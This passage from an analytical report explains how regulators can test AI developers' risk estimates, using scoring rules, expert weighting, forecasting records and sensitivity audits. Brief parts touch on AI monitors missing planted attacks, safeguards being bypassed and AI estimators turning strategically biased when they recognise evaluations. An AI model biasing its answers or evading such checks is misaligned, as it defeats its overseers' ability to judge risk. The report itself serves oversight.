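The analyst can't change the last term, and the term before it is zero only if *r* equals *q*, so the expected penalty is lowest when the analyst reports what they believe. An analyst who believes 20% and reports 20% expects a penalty of 0.16. Reporting 5% raises it to 0.1825. Many natural-looking rules don't reward honest reporting in this way. If the bank used the difference between forecast and outcome as the penalty, without squaring it, the same analyst would do best by reporting 0%.

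The Brier score has two weaknesses that matter for AI. The first is that it barely penalizes errors about rare events. If the true chance is 1 in 50, a developer who reports 1 in 1,000 receives an average penalty only 0.0004 higher per question than one who reports the true chance. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, penalizes such errors more heavily because its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. When a rare event occurs, a forecast of 1 in 1,000 receives a penalty of 6.9 and a forecast of 1 in 50 receives 3.9, whereas the Brier penalties are almost equal at 0.998 and 0.960. The second weakness, which the logarithmic score shares, is that the regulator has to wait for the event.

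The other weakness is that a proper scoring rule only encourages honesty in people who care about their score. A developer that can release a profitable AI system by reporting a low risk has a much stronger reason to do so than to earn a good score.

### Cooke's classical model

Risk analysts have long had a method for giving more weight to experts who score well on test questions. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, calls it the classical model because it tests experts much as classical statistics tests hypotheses. Along with the questions they need answered, the organiser asks seed questions from the experts' own field. The organiser knows the answers to these, or soon will, but the experts don't. For a cyber risk model, a seed question might ask how many of a set of hacking exercises an unreleased AI system had solved.

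For every question, an expert gives three numbers: a value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These split the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is calibrated, the true answers should fall into these intervals with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% (Cooke, 2022, *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*). With 20 seed questions, the intervals should contain about 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers.

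The calibration score measures how surprising the actual split would be if the expert were calibrated. With *s* for the observed shares and *p* for the expected ones, the test statistic is:

2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

The score is the probability that a calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large, based on a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. An expert whose 20 answers split 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.62. An expert whose answers split 4, 6, 5 and 5 scores about 0.001, because nine true values fell outside the expert's ranges, when only two should have.

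An expert could do well on this test by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke adds an information score, which rises as the ranges narrow. The organiser sets a background range for each question, often treating all values in it as equally likely, and measures how much more concentrated the expert's distribution is. If the background runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 5, 50 and 95 adds no information and scores 0, while one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15.

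An expert's weight is their calibration score times their information score, except that anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off gets no weight. Suppose the expert with a calibration score of 0.62 has an information score of 1, and the overconfident expert has an information score of 2. Their products are 0.62 and about 0.002, so narrow ranges do almost nothing to make up for poor calibration.

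Experts regularly do poorly on such tests. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. The questions were about the experts' own subjects, which is a good reason not to accept an AI developer's probabilities just because of its staff's credentials.

### Whether the weights work on new questions

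It is much less clear that weighting the experts improves the result. A performance-weighted combination will look good on the questions that set the weights, just as a bank's model looks good on the data its developers used. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weighting beat equal weighting on those questions in all but one of the 33 studies.

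Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether performance weights keep their advantage over equal weights on questions that were not used to set them. Clemen removed one seed question at a time, set the weights with the rest and predicted the missing answer. The test found no significant difference between performance weights and equal weights. Clemen also asked whether the weights encourage honesty on each question. Cooke's scores reward honesty over a long run of questions, which leaves room for an expert to be less than honest on a single one.

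Lin and Cheng (2009) ran a similar test in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*. Weighting experts by performance and weighting them equally both did better than relying on the single best expert, but performance weighting lost much of its apparent lead over equal weighting.

The leave-one-out test is slightly biased against performance weights. If an expert did badly on one question, leaving it out raises that expert's score, so the expert gets extra weight on the question they got wrong. But the weights are also fragile. In a reply to Clemen, Cooke acknowledged that with only ten seed questions, removing one question or expert at a time often changes the combination's calibration score by a factor of two or three.

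Colson and Cooke therefore held back a fifth of the seed questions at a time, scored each method by multiplying calibration by information, and averaged the scores over all such splits. Performance weights scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand tries if the methods were equally good. One of the two researchers also invented performance weighting, but the data come from professional studies and others can repeat the calculation.

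On the questions held back, the performance-weighted combination beat equal weighting because it was about twice as informative, although it had only about 75% of the statistical accuracy. That suits someone who wants a sharp estimate. A regulator who mainly fears an upper limit that is too low might sensibly prefer the wider ranges of equal weighting, and use seed questions only to remove the worst experts.

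One study suggests that removing the worst experts needn't take many test questions. *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment* examined experts' estimates of whether two invasive fish would settle in Lake Erie. Weighting experts by their performance worked somewhat less well on new questions than on the original ones, but it still beat weighting them equally. The analysis suggested that one or two seed questions, which have known answers, were enough to predict which method would do better.

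### How forecasters did on AI progress

Seed questions about AI go out of date quickly. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, provides direct evidence of how well people have predicted developments in AI. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament brought together superforecasters and experts in fields relevant to human survival. Participants forecast events a few years away and risks up to 2100, and tried to persuade one another.

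Three years later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 169 participants on the 38 of the 172 questions that had answers by then. Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
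| Score reached on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four questions were independent, these outcomes would be about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. The evidence for the experts is much weaker than that because the questions are far from independent: a single misjudgment about the pace of AI would make all four forecasts less accurate. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

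The participants also overestimated progress in some technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The participants expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

Individual participants, expert or not, failed to beat two crude formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the existing trend. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and such formulas do well on both. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend formula. A regulator who scores a developer's predictions should also score a simple trend line on the same questions, to avoid mistaking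 good results on easy questions for skill.

The Institute had also hoped to learn whose views on long-term risk to trust. In the original tournament, the median domain expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Short-term accuracy didn't help to choose between the two groups, because its correlations with participants' estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero.

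### Forecasts of biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute then asked about parts of a risk model. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% assuming that AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to fix experiments that have gone wrong.

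Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI systems had probably also passed another of the milestones, a test with long written answers about biological threats.

A regulator can check whether such answers fit together without waiting for an epidemic. Let *m* be an expert's probability that AI reaches the milestone in time, and *x* the risk if it doesn't. The overall estimate has to be the average of the two cases:

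0.3% = m × 1.5% + (1 − m) × x

Since *x* can't be negative, *m* is at most 20%, which is consistent with expecting the milestone after 2030. One person's answers should fit the formula exactly, though group medians may not. Once o3 passed the test, an expert who stood by the earlier answers should have revised their forecast to about 1.5%.

A later survey suggests that experts didn't change their estimates that much. After o3's result was known, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people for the chance of a similar outbreak in 2028. Their slightly broader definition also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3%. The two surveys used different panels, so perhaps nobody contradicted themselves. People may also overstate how much a future test result would change their minds.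 A regulator could check this by asking the same experts again as soon as a model reaches the milestone.

The 77 respondents also predicted the results of Active Site's laboratory trial, in which novices tried to complete the steps for making a virus with or without AI.

| | Success with internet only | Success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virology experts, median | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% |
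| All 77, median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest and the virologists did worst, although the groups were small and the differences between them uncertain. The ranking also depends on what the regulator scores. A risk model that multiplies a baseline by an uplift uses the ratio of novices' success rate with AI to their rate without it. The virologists' medians imply a ratio of 1.3, while the superforecasters' imply a ratio of 2. The trial refuted the forecasts of how many novices would succeed, but it was too small to rule out either ratio.

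Together, the surveys found errors in opposite directions. Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests and overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. If a risk model multiplies these two estimates, the errors partly cancel, and the total can look reasonable even when both inputs are wrong. A regulator should therefore score forecasts of capability separately from forecasts of its effects.

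### Human panels and simulated experts

SaferAI's cyber models depend on a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates separately, see one another's reasoning and then revise. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* and recruited nine. The ransomware model had ten parameters and five levels of AI capability, so an expert could be asked for 50 estimates in each of two rounds. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. Superforecasters led a discussion between the rounds.

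The study gave all nine experts equal weight and compared them with one another instead of with known answers. If experts understand how uncertain they are, those far from the group's average should give wider ranges. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts seem to have had little idea when their estimates were far from the group's. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the figure without it. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. A dozen seed questions (questions with known answers) would have shown which experts to trust, but would have meant more work for people who were already hard to recruit.

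For the other eight models, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in five invented roles, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware model, which both panels estimated, the AI panel's probabilities were within 6% of the human panel's on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. A risk model multiplies these estimates together, so in some comparisons the human panel's increase in total risk was more than ten times the AI panel's. The AI panel also sometimes gave a more capable AI system less uplift than a weaker one, which should be impossible because the more capable system could do everything the weaker one could.

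*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) cites earlier studies in which AI systems forecast ordinary events almost as accurately as human crowds. Those forecasts can be checked against what happened, but nobody ever observes an attacker's true chance of success against a typical company.

Lorenz and Fritz therefore tested AI panels on a close substitute with known answers. They hid one AI system's success rate on a set of hacking tasks and asked the panel to estimate it from the other systems' results. Panels made from two leading systems, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the mean of the other results. When the researchers hid the names of the systems and benchmarks, the predictions became nearly useless on two of the three benchmarks, so the panels were using relevant knowledge.

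The ranges were much worse than the best guesses. Depending on the benchmark, the true value lay inside a panelist's plausible range only 39% to 80% of the time. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading the ranges as confidence intervals, and a risk model that used them that way in a simulation would understate its uncertainty. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden system was better than all the systems the panel had seen, which is usually the case when a developer assesses a new frontier system.

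An AI panel also contains less variety than it appears to. In the first round, changing the invented role moved the estimates by an average of 2.4 percentage points, and changing the underlying AI system moved them by 4.8. After the panelists had seen a summary of one another's views, the role moved them by 0.5 points and the system by 4.4. Five roles played by one system are therefore closer to one expert than to five. In an exercise on ransom payments, four of the five panelists on each panel made the same mistake. The question was about the average payment among victims who pay, which the briefing gave as $550,000, but these panelists multiplied it by the 30% of victims who pay and started from $165,000. The researchers found the error by reading the panelists' reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again, which would have taken months with a human panel.

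The method is fast, but it is open to the objection that it is circular. Jackson and colleagues point out that the estimator has the same kind of design as the system under assessment, and that its answers could become strategically biased as AI systems get better at recognising evaluations. Even without strategic bias, if AI systems in general miss how a certain skill helps an attacker, an AI panel will leave that uplift out of the model that should reveal it. SaferAI's panel did give lower estimates of quantities than the humans did, although nobody knows which were right.

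A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring estimates from a panel of AI systems built by several developers, and by having humans estimate a random sample of the parameters without seeing the panel's figures. Seed questions should look exactly like the real ones, so that a system can't take more care over the questions used to score it. Systems trained on similar data would still share some errors, so a developer shouldn't rely on an AI panel alone for a parameter that decides whether a release goes ahead.

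### A developer's track record

The same tests can apply to a company. METR has complained that developers' risk reports contain too few falsifiable predictions, and a regulator could ask for them directly. Before each release, the developer would register dated probabilities for events that will become known within months. Here is an invented record for one AI system:

| Prediction registered before release | Probability | Happened? | Squared error |
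|---|---|---|---|
| The system solves over 70% of a named set of hacking exercises | 60% | Yes | 0.160 |
| Monitoring misses at least one of 20 planted attacks | 10% | Yes | 0.810 |
| A safeguard is off for more than a day within six months | 5% | No | 0.003 |
| An outside evaluator gets past the biological safeguards within a week | 30% | Yes | 0.490 |
| The system causes a serious incident during internal use within six months | 5% | No | 0.003 |

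The average is 0.29, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Five predictions are too few to conclude much, but the two large errors both concern safeguards, so a reviewer should look there next.

A longer record can support a formal test. Suppose a developer has registered 40 possible failures over several releases and given each a 5% chance. If those estimates are right and the failures are independent, about two should occur, and five or more would occur only about 5% of the time. If the true chance of each failure were 15%, a regulator who objects at five or more would catch the error about three times in four. Because the test assumes independence, one software fault that disables several safeguards should count as one failure.

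The regulator should choose most of the questions, because a developer that chose them all could fill the list with things it is sure about. The regulator should also keep the core of the list the same from one release to the next. Withdrawn predictions have to stay on the record. Some predictions would reveal dangerous or commercially sensitive details, so the developer could file them with the regulator under seal and publish the scores later.

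A developer that predicts few incidents will look accurate if it overlooks the ones it has, as Anthropic at first did with its break-ins. The regulator should therefore give more weight to predictions about evaluators' findings, which are harder for the developer to influence. Before METR or the UK AI Security Institute begins an evaluation, the developer could register what it expects them to find, and the regulator would soon learn how well the developer understands its AI system.

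### From ordinary questions to catastrophes

People who score well on such questions might not be good at estimating the risk of rare catastrophes. In the tournament, short-term accuracy had almost no connection with estimates of long-term risk, and the survey on the laboratory trial found only a weak connection. The 15 people who best predicted the trial's results gave a median estimate of 0.18% for a major outbreak, compared with 0.3% for all respondents. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them.

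These findings show that forecasters who are accurate on short-term questions and those who are not hold similar views about catastrophe, and nobody yet knows which views are right. A regulator therefore can't expect the most accurate forecasters to settle the matter, although the findings don't prove that short-term accuracy is useless.

Lorenz and Fritz reply that a failure is still informative. They treat calibration on questions with known answers as a necessary condition, so failing disqualifies an estimator, but passing doesn't show that it is reliable. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose half of all developers estimate risk well, and that 90% of the good ones and 50% of the bad ones pass a test on ordinary questions. A pass then raises the probability that a developer is good from 50% to 64%, and a failure lowers it to 17%.

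The reply is strongest for risk models that break a catastrophe into steps. The final figure may be 1 in 100,000, but most of the inputs are ordinary probabilities, such as a 40% chance that an attacker gets past a monitor. If a developer understates each of six such inputs by 30%, the final figure will be too low by a factor of 8.5. Scores on ordinary questions can reveal this bias. They are much less useful for judging a single direct guess at the chance of catastrophe, and they don't help with a scenario that everybody forgot.

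If a developer scores poorly, the regulator could correct its inputs. Disqualifying the company would often be too blunt, particularly if one misjudgment about the pace of AI spoiled several answers. If events that a developer rated 5% likely have happened 15% of the time over a long record, the regulator can replace each 5% estimate in the risk model with 15% and check whether the conclusion still holds. The regulator can't correct an input of 1 in 10,000 this way, because no developer will ever have a long enough record of such predictions.

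## Sensitivity analysis and sensitivity audits

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output changes when its inputs or assumptions change. A regulator who replaces a developer's 5% estimates with 15% and recalculates the risk is doing a simple version. This requires only the risk model, so it works even for catastrophes that have never happened. *Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes it from uncertainty analysis, which gives every input a range and calculates how uncertain the output is. Sensitivity analysis then identifies the inputs responsible for that uncertainty.

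### Changing one input at a time

In the invoice-fraud model without AI, 40 criminal groups cause losses of $6 million a year. Suppose the analyst is unsure about four of the inputs: the number of groups, the attempts each group makes, the chance that a payment escapes a check, and the average loss per fraud. The analyst treats the model's figure for each of these inputs as a median and sees a 5% chance that the true value is more than three times as high.

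Analysts usually change one input at a time. Tripling the number of groups raises the loss from $6 million to $18 million, and so does tripling any one of the other three inputs. The analyst might report that all four inputs matter equally and that a pessimistic value for any one of them raises the loss to only $18 million.

That is correct but misleading, because the inputs multiply. Tripling both groups and attempts produces a loss of $54 million, whereas adding their separate increases would suggest $30 million. The $24 million difference is an interaction, an effect that appears only when inputs change together. Tripling all four inputs produces a loss of $486 million.

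Changing one part of a risk model at a time can miss the effect of safeguards that back each other up. Suppose an AI developer has a monitor that stops dangerous actions and a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, that contains them, and harm occurs only if both fail. An analyst who switches off either one in the model sees no harm, because the other still works. Each safeguard then looks unnecessary, and a developer who believed this result could remove both.

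The approach also leaves most combinations untested. If each input's range is one side of a box, the analyst starts at the centre and moves parallel to one side at a time, so every tested point lies inside the largest ball that fits in the box. With two inputs, this ball is a circle that covers 79% of a square, but with ten inputs, as in SaferAI's ransomware model, it fills about 0.25% of the box.

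*What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) criticizes sensitivity analyses that vary one input at a time, which appear even in *Science* and *Nature*. It borrows a comparison from the writer Sam Savage, that nobody can test a scaffold made of several connected stairs by shaking one stair at a time. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) later reviewed published practice systematically and found many of the analyses false.

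### Varying all the inputs at once

A better method varies every input at the same time and then divides the variance of the output among them. Variance is a measure of spread, the average squared distance from the mean. The standard way to divide it uses Sobol indices, named after the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol. For an output Y and an input Xᵢ, the first-order index is:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

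E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average output when Xᵢ is fixed at a particular value and the other inputs vary. If these averages differ greatly across values of Xᵢ, the input matters a lot on its own. The index is the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the input's true value.

The total index also counts the interactions in which the input takes part:

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

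To find the total index of an input Xᵢ, the analyst fixes every other input and measures how much of the output's variance remains. If the index is close to zero, the analyst can set Xᵢ to any value in its range without much effect on the output.

If the four uncertain inputs to the fraud model are independent and lognormal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), each has a first-order index of 11% and a total index of 43%. The first-order indices add up to only 45%, so interactions cause the other 55% of the variance. An investigation that established the exact number of criminal groups would remove only about a ninth of the variance in the estimated loss.

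The calculation takes little computing power for most AI risk models. In a common scheme for estimating both indices, the number of model runs is the sample size multiplied by two more than the number of inputs. With ten inputs and a sample of 1,000, that is 12,000 runs, which an ordinary computer can finish quickly if the risk model only multiplies a few numbers.

The results depend on which output the analyst chooses. If the analyst studies the logarithm of the loss instead, the interactions vanish and each input accounts for 25% of the variance, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. A regulator who wants to know whether losses will exceed $50 million should therefore ask for an analysis of that question.

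### When the inputs rise together

The standard Sobol calculation and the figures above both assume that the inputs are independent. Dropping that assumption changes the fraud estimate far more than tripling any single input does.

An input whose 95th percentile is three times its median has a standard deviation of σ = ln 3 / 1.645 = 0.668 on the logarithmic scale. If four such inputs are independent, high values of one often coincide with low values of another, and the spread of the total grows only with the square root of four:

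95th percentile = $6m × 3^√4 = $54m
Mean = $6m × exp(4σ²/2) ≈ $15m

If they are fully correlated, all four are high or low together:

95th percentile = $6m × 3⁴ = $486m
Mean = $6m × exp(16σ²/2) ≈ $213m

The table adds a middle case in which the logarithms of any two inputs have a correlation of 0.5.

| Relationship between the inputs | Median loss | Mean loss | 95th percentile | Chance of more than $50m |
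|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | $6m | $15m | $54m | 6% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | $6m | $56m | $194m | 16% |
| Fully correlated | $6m | $213m | $486m | 21% |

The median is the same in every row, so a risk report that gave only a best guess of $6 million would look identical in all three cases. The highest mean is slightly too high because it includes rare cases in which the chance of escaping a check exceeds 100%. Capping that chance at 100% lowers the mean to about $200 million.

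Inputs are likely to rise together when they depend on the same AI system. In the fraud model, a capable system could raise all four inputs. It could help payments escape the checks, allow more attempts, attract groups that previously lacked the skill, and let criminals use better forgeries to ask for larger sums. Jackson and colleagues give an example from hacking, where an AI system that helps create malicious software will probably also help hide it from defenders.

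Some inputs are negatively correlated. Criminals who make more attempts may turn to smaller companies, which would lower the average loss. A developer could use this to argue that assuming full correlation is too pessimistic, and it usually is. But independence is also an assumption about how the inputs are related, and it needs evidence.

Before 2008, banks combined up to two thousand home loans into one security and used a formula by David X. Li to estimate how likely the loans were to default together. According to Saltelli and colleagues, the banks estimated the correlation between defaults from a short period of rising house prices, when joint defaults were rare, and the formula stopped working when prices fell.

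Jackson and colleagues warn that the parameters needed to describe such correlations can be too uncertain to be useful. It is often simpler to add the common cause to the model as a separate input. In the middle row of the table, a single factor for the quality of the AI system would account for 80% of the variance in the logarithm of the loss, and the part specific to each of the four original inputs would account for only 5%. An analyst who saw this would switch from counting criminal groups to testing the AI system.

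### The seven rules of a sensitivity audit

All these calculations assume that the model's formula is correct. A sensitivity audit is a wider review that also examines the model's framing, its hidden assumptions and the interests behind it. Saltelli and colleagues set out seven rules for such an audit. The table lists them in Lo Piano and colleagues' current wording, each with a question a regulator could ask an AI developer about its risk report.

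| Rule | Question for the developer |
|---|---|
| Check against a rhetorical use of mathematics | Would a one-page calculation reach the same conclusion? |
| Adopt an "assumption hunting" attitude | What has to be true, including things the report leaves unsaid, for the risk to be low? |
| Detect garbage in, garbage out | Who chose each range, and does the conclusion survive if the ranges are twice as wide? |
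| Find sensitive assumptions before they find you | Which smallest change would raise the rating, and did you look for it before publication? |
| Aim for transparency | Can an outsider with the same inputs reproduce the result? |
| Do the right sums, not just the sums right | Who could suffer harm that the report does not count? |
| Perform thorough, state-of-the-art uncertainty and sensitivity analyses | Did you vary all the uncertain inputs together, including the choice of scenario? |

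The rule on rhetoric addresses the concern that a modeller with enough parameters can adjust them to produce almost any result. The "Latinorum" in the title of the 2012 paper is the Latin that a priest uses to confuse a parishioner in Alessandro Manzoni's novel *The Betrothed*. Lo Piano and colleagues add that larger models carry more authority and discourage criticism. The length of an AI risk report can have the same effect, even if the report contains few equations.

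Assumption hunting is necessary because modellers forget what they assumed. One group of reviewers examined an estimate of the cost of a large nuclear accident and found 30 calculation steps and assumptions. When the reviewers showed these to people with a stake in the decision, most of them rejected the model as a guide to policy.

The philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz use "garbage in, garbage out" in a narrower sense than usual, to mean understating the uncertainty of the inputs because an honest range would make the output useless. In the fraud model with fully correlated inputs, an analyst who wanted to keep the output's 95th percentile below $50 million would have to claim that each input's 95th percentile is at most 1.7 times its median. A regulator who saw all four ranges end near 1.7 times the median should ask how the analyst arrived at them.

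People can also exaggerate uncertainty. Tobacco companies did so to dispute the harm from smoking, and an AI company that opposed a new rule could insist that nobody can estimate the risk. The economist Edward Leamer proposed a test that guards against both understating and exaggerating uncertainty. A conclusion is sturdy only if the range of assumptions is wide enough to be believable and the resulting range of answers is narrow enough to be useful. The fraud model's conclusion that losses will stay below $50 million fails this test when each input has a threefold range. The model still passes as a guide to choosing safeguards, because the telephone call to the supplier works better than tighter checks on new accounts whatever values the four inputs take.

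A developer has a self-interested reason to look for sensitive assumptions early. If critics are the first to find that a small change reverses the conclusion, the developer will have trouble persuading anyone that the rest of the risk model is sound.

Transparency is harder for AI risk models than for most policy models, since a detailed attack scenario could help an attacker. Some participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper thought that a risk model's structure is often more useful to outsiders than its exact parameter values, and less dangerous to share. A developer could therefore publish the structure and show the values only to the regulator. Transparency rules can also be a pretext for slowing regulation down. Saltelli and colleagues mention American proposals on data quality that critics saw this way.

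The rule about the right sums concerns what the model leaves out and who loses as a result. Dutch researchers call the common mistake of studying what is easiest to examine "lampposting", after the drunk who looks for his keys under the street lamp because the light is better there. The blogger thezvi finds it odd that Anthropic's August risk report leaves cyberattacks out of its core threats, but understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own.

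For the final rule, Saltelli and colleagues recommend analyzing the entire chain of reasoning at once, because separate analyses of each part miss interactions between the parts. They would also treat the scenario as one of the inputs. If a developer reports three scenarios, each with its own small sensitivity analysis, it is hard to tell whether the choice of scenario matters more than everything else.

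### Grading where a number came from

Two parameters can have similar ranges even though one comes from a large experiment and the other from a guess. Funtowicz and Ravetz designed the NUSAP scheme (numeral, unit, spread, assessment, pedigree) in 1990 to record this difference. The assessment is a brief overall judgment, such as "optimistic", and the pedigree describes how the number was produced.

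Reviewers grade the pedigree on several criteria, each scored from 0 to 4. Saltelli and colleagues list four that suit a measured quantity: how closely the evidence represents that quantity, how much direct measurement there is, how rigorous the method was, and whether anyone has checked the result independently. The next table applies the scheme to one parameter from Active Site's laboratory trial and one from the fraud model with AI. Its pedigree scores are only illustrative.

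| | Effect of AI on novices in the laboratory | Chance that a payment escapes a check, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Numeral | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Unit | Completion rate with AI divided by the rate without | Probability per payment |
| Spread | 0.2 to 2.8 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Assessment | Sound but out of date | One analyst's guess |
| Pedigree: closeness to the real quantity | 2 | 1 |
| Pedigree: measurement | 3 | 0 |
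| Pedigree: rigour | 4 | 1 |
| Pedigree: independent checks | 1 | 0 |

The pedigree shows that the guess has much less support than the trial. Someone comparing only the spreads would still prefer the guess, because its highest value is three times its lowest, while the trial's highest is 14 times its lowest. Lo Piano and colleagues think the exact pedigree scores matter less than the discussion needed to agree on them.

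A regulator can combine the pedigree with the sensitivity analysis to find the parameters that need attention, which are both sensitive and poorly supported. A poor pedigree matters little if the result hardly depends on the parameter, and a sensitive parameter is less worrying if good measurements support it. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency includes NUSAP in its guidance on uncertainty.

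### Three audits

Dutch researchers used this approach on an estimate of how many children get leukaemia because of overhead power lines. The government had asked the national public health institute to calculate the number assuming that the lines do cause the disease. The institute estimated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, compared with a national total of about 110.

The auditors found 35 assumptions behind this figure, some of which the institute's report did not mention. They then held a workshop, which the institute's experts attended, to rank the assumptions by their likely influence and grade their pedigree. The assumptions ranked most influential had the weakest pedigree. The causal link that the government had told the institute to assume ranked first. The worst problems were also in figures the institute had taken from other fields, such as the relative risk for children who live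 near the lines, so a reviewer who checked only the institute's own work would have missed them. AI risk models that use benchmark scores or counts of cybercrime rely on outside figures in much the same way.

The audit of the Stern Review was more hostile. This 2006 British government report, led by the economist Nicholas Stern, concluded that acting on climate change immediately would cost less than living with the consequences. Critics changed one input, the pure rate of time preference, which is the rate at which a model discounts harm only because it happens later. Stern set it at 0.1% a year, so harm in 100 years counts for 90% as much as the same harm today. At 1.5%, which some critics preferred, it counts for 23%, and harm in 200 years counts for 5%.

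Quiggin (2006), in *Sensitivity analysis*, identified this rate as the crucial parameter. Mityakov and Rühl (2009) tested how far the Review's conclusions depend on it, and argued that a rate near zero discriminates against people alive now in favour of later generations. Stern responded with his own sensitivity analysis only after the dispute had begun. Lo Piano and colleagues report that it looked weak when auditors examined it. The auditors also criticised Stern's opponents. They thought both sides had taken very uncertain numbers at face value over a two-century horizon and seemed to be defending positions they already held.

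Sensitivity analysis could show that the conclusion in this dispute depended heavily on the time preference, but it could not settle the choice between 0.1% and 1.5%, which is mainly an ethical one. An AI risk report contains similar choices, such as how many deaths make a harm "catastrophic". A regulator should find these choices and decide which ones a developer may make alone.

PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, ranks countries by their pupils' results, and 79 countries took part in 2018. The published margins of error cover only the statistical error in each country's score. Lo Piano and colleagues point out that some countries left out more than 5% of eligible pupils, for example those with special needs or recent immigrants, although the test's designers regarded 5% as the limit for a representative sample. Weaker pupils are also more likely to miss the test. If all these uncertainties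 were varied together, a country's rank might fairly be given as somewhere between fifth and twentieth.

Nobody outside the OECD had the data to do that calculation properly, and earlier calls for such tests had gone unanswered. The audit therefore showed that the rankings were less certain than they looked, but not which countries were ranked wrongly. An AI regulator without the power to demand data would often be in the same position.

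The European Commission and SAPEA, a group of European academies that advises it, both recommend sensitivity auditing. The Commission's guidance on assessing proposed laws also describes how to do a full sensitivity analysis. Officials should choose one output, discuss with outsiders which inputs may matter and what ranges to give them, and then vary all the inputs together. This is a useful precedent, but the Commission's endorsement of sensitivity auditing is not fully independent, because its Joint Research Centre helped develop the method and lists the restatement of the rules by Saltelli and Funtowicz (2014) among its publications. The guidance covers evidence for new laws and places no duty on AI developers.

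Modellers have objected to the suspicious tone of such audits. One of them, in PLOS's *whether environmental modellers are wrong*, questions whether a partial analysis of uncertainty indicates bad motives, since a shortage of time, computing power or statistical skill could explain it just as well. The modeller adds that accusations make colleagues less willing to widen their uncertainty ranges. Avoiding accusations is good advice for a regulator's first request. The argument is less persuasive when a model's owner gains from a low estimate of risk, as JPMorgan's traders did, but a regulator can avoid the question of motive by requiring the full analysis from every developer.

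### Auditing an argument in words

The misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report rests on claims rather than numbers, but a reviewer can still do a sensitivity analysis by listing the claims, supposing each in turn is false, and checking whether the conclusion still follows from the others. If it doesn't, the reviewer asks what evidence supports that claim and whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false.

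| Claim supposed false | Does the rating of "low" still follow? |
|---|---|
| 1. The AI systems lack strong covert capabilities | No, because most of the other claims lose much of their evidence |
| 2. Known misalignment would do little harm | Yes, if Claim 5 holds |
| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Doubtful, because only the weak Claim 6 remains |
| 4. Unknown, context-dependent misalignment has low expected harm | Yes, if Claim 5 holds |
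| 5. Most harm from known or context-dependent misalignment would be mitigated | Yes, if Claims 2 and 4 hold |
| 6. Harm from pervasive misalignment would somewhat likely be mitigated | Yes, if Claim 3 holds |
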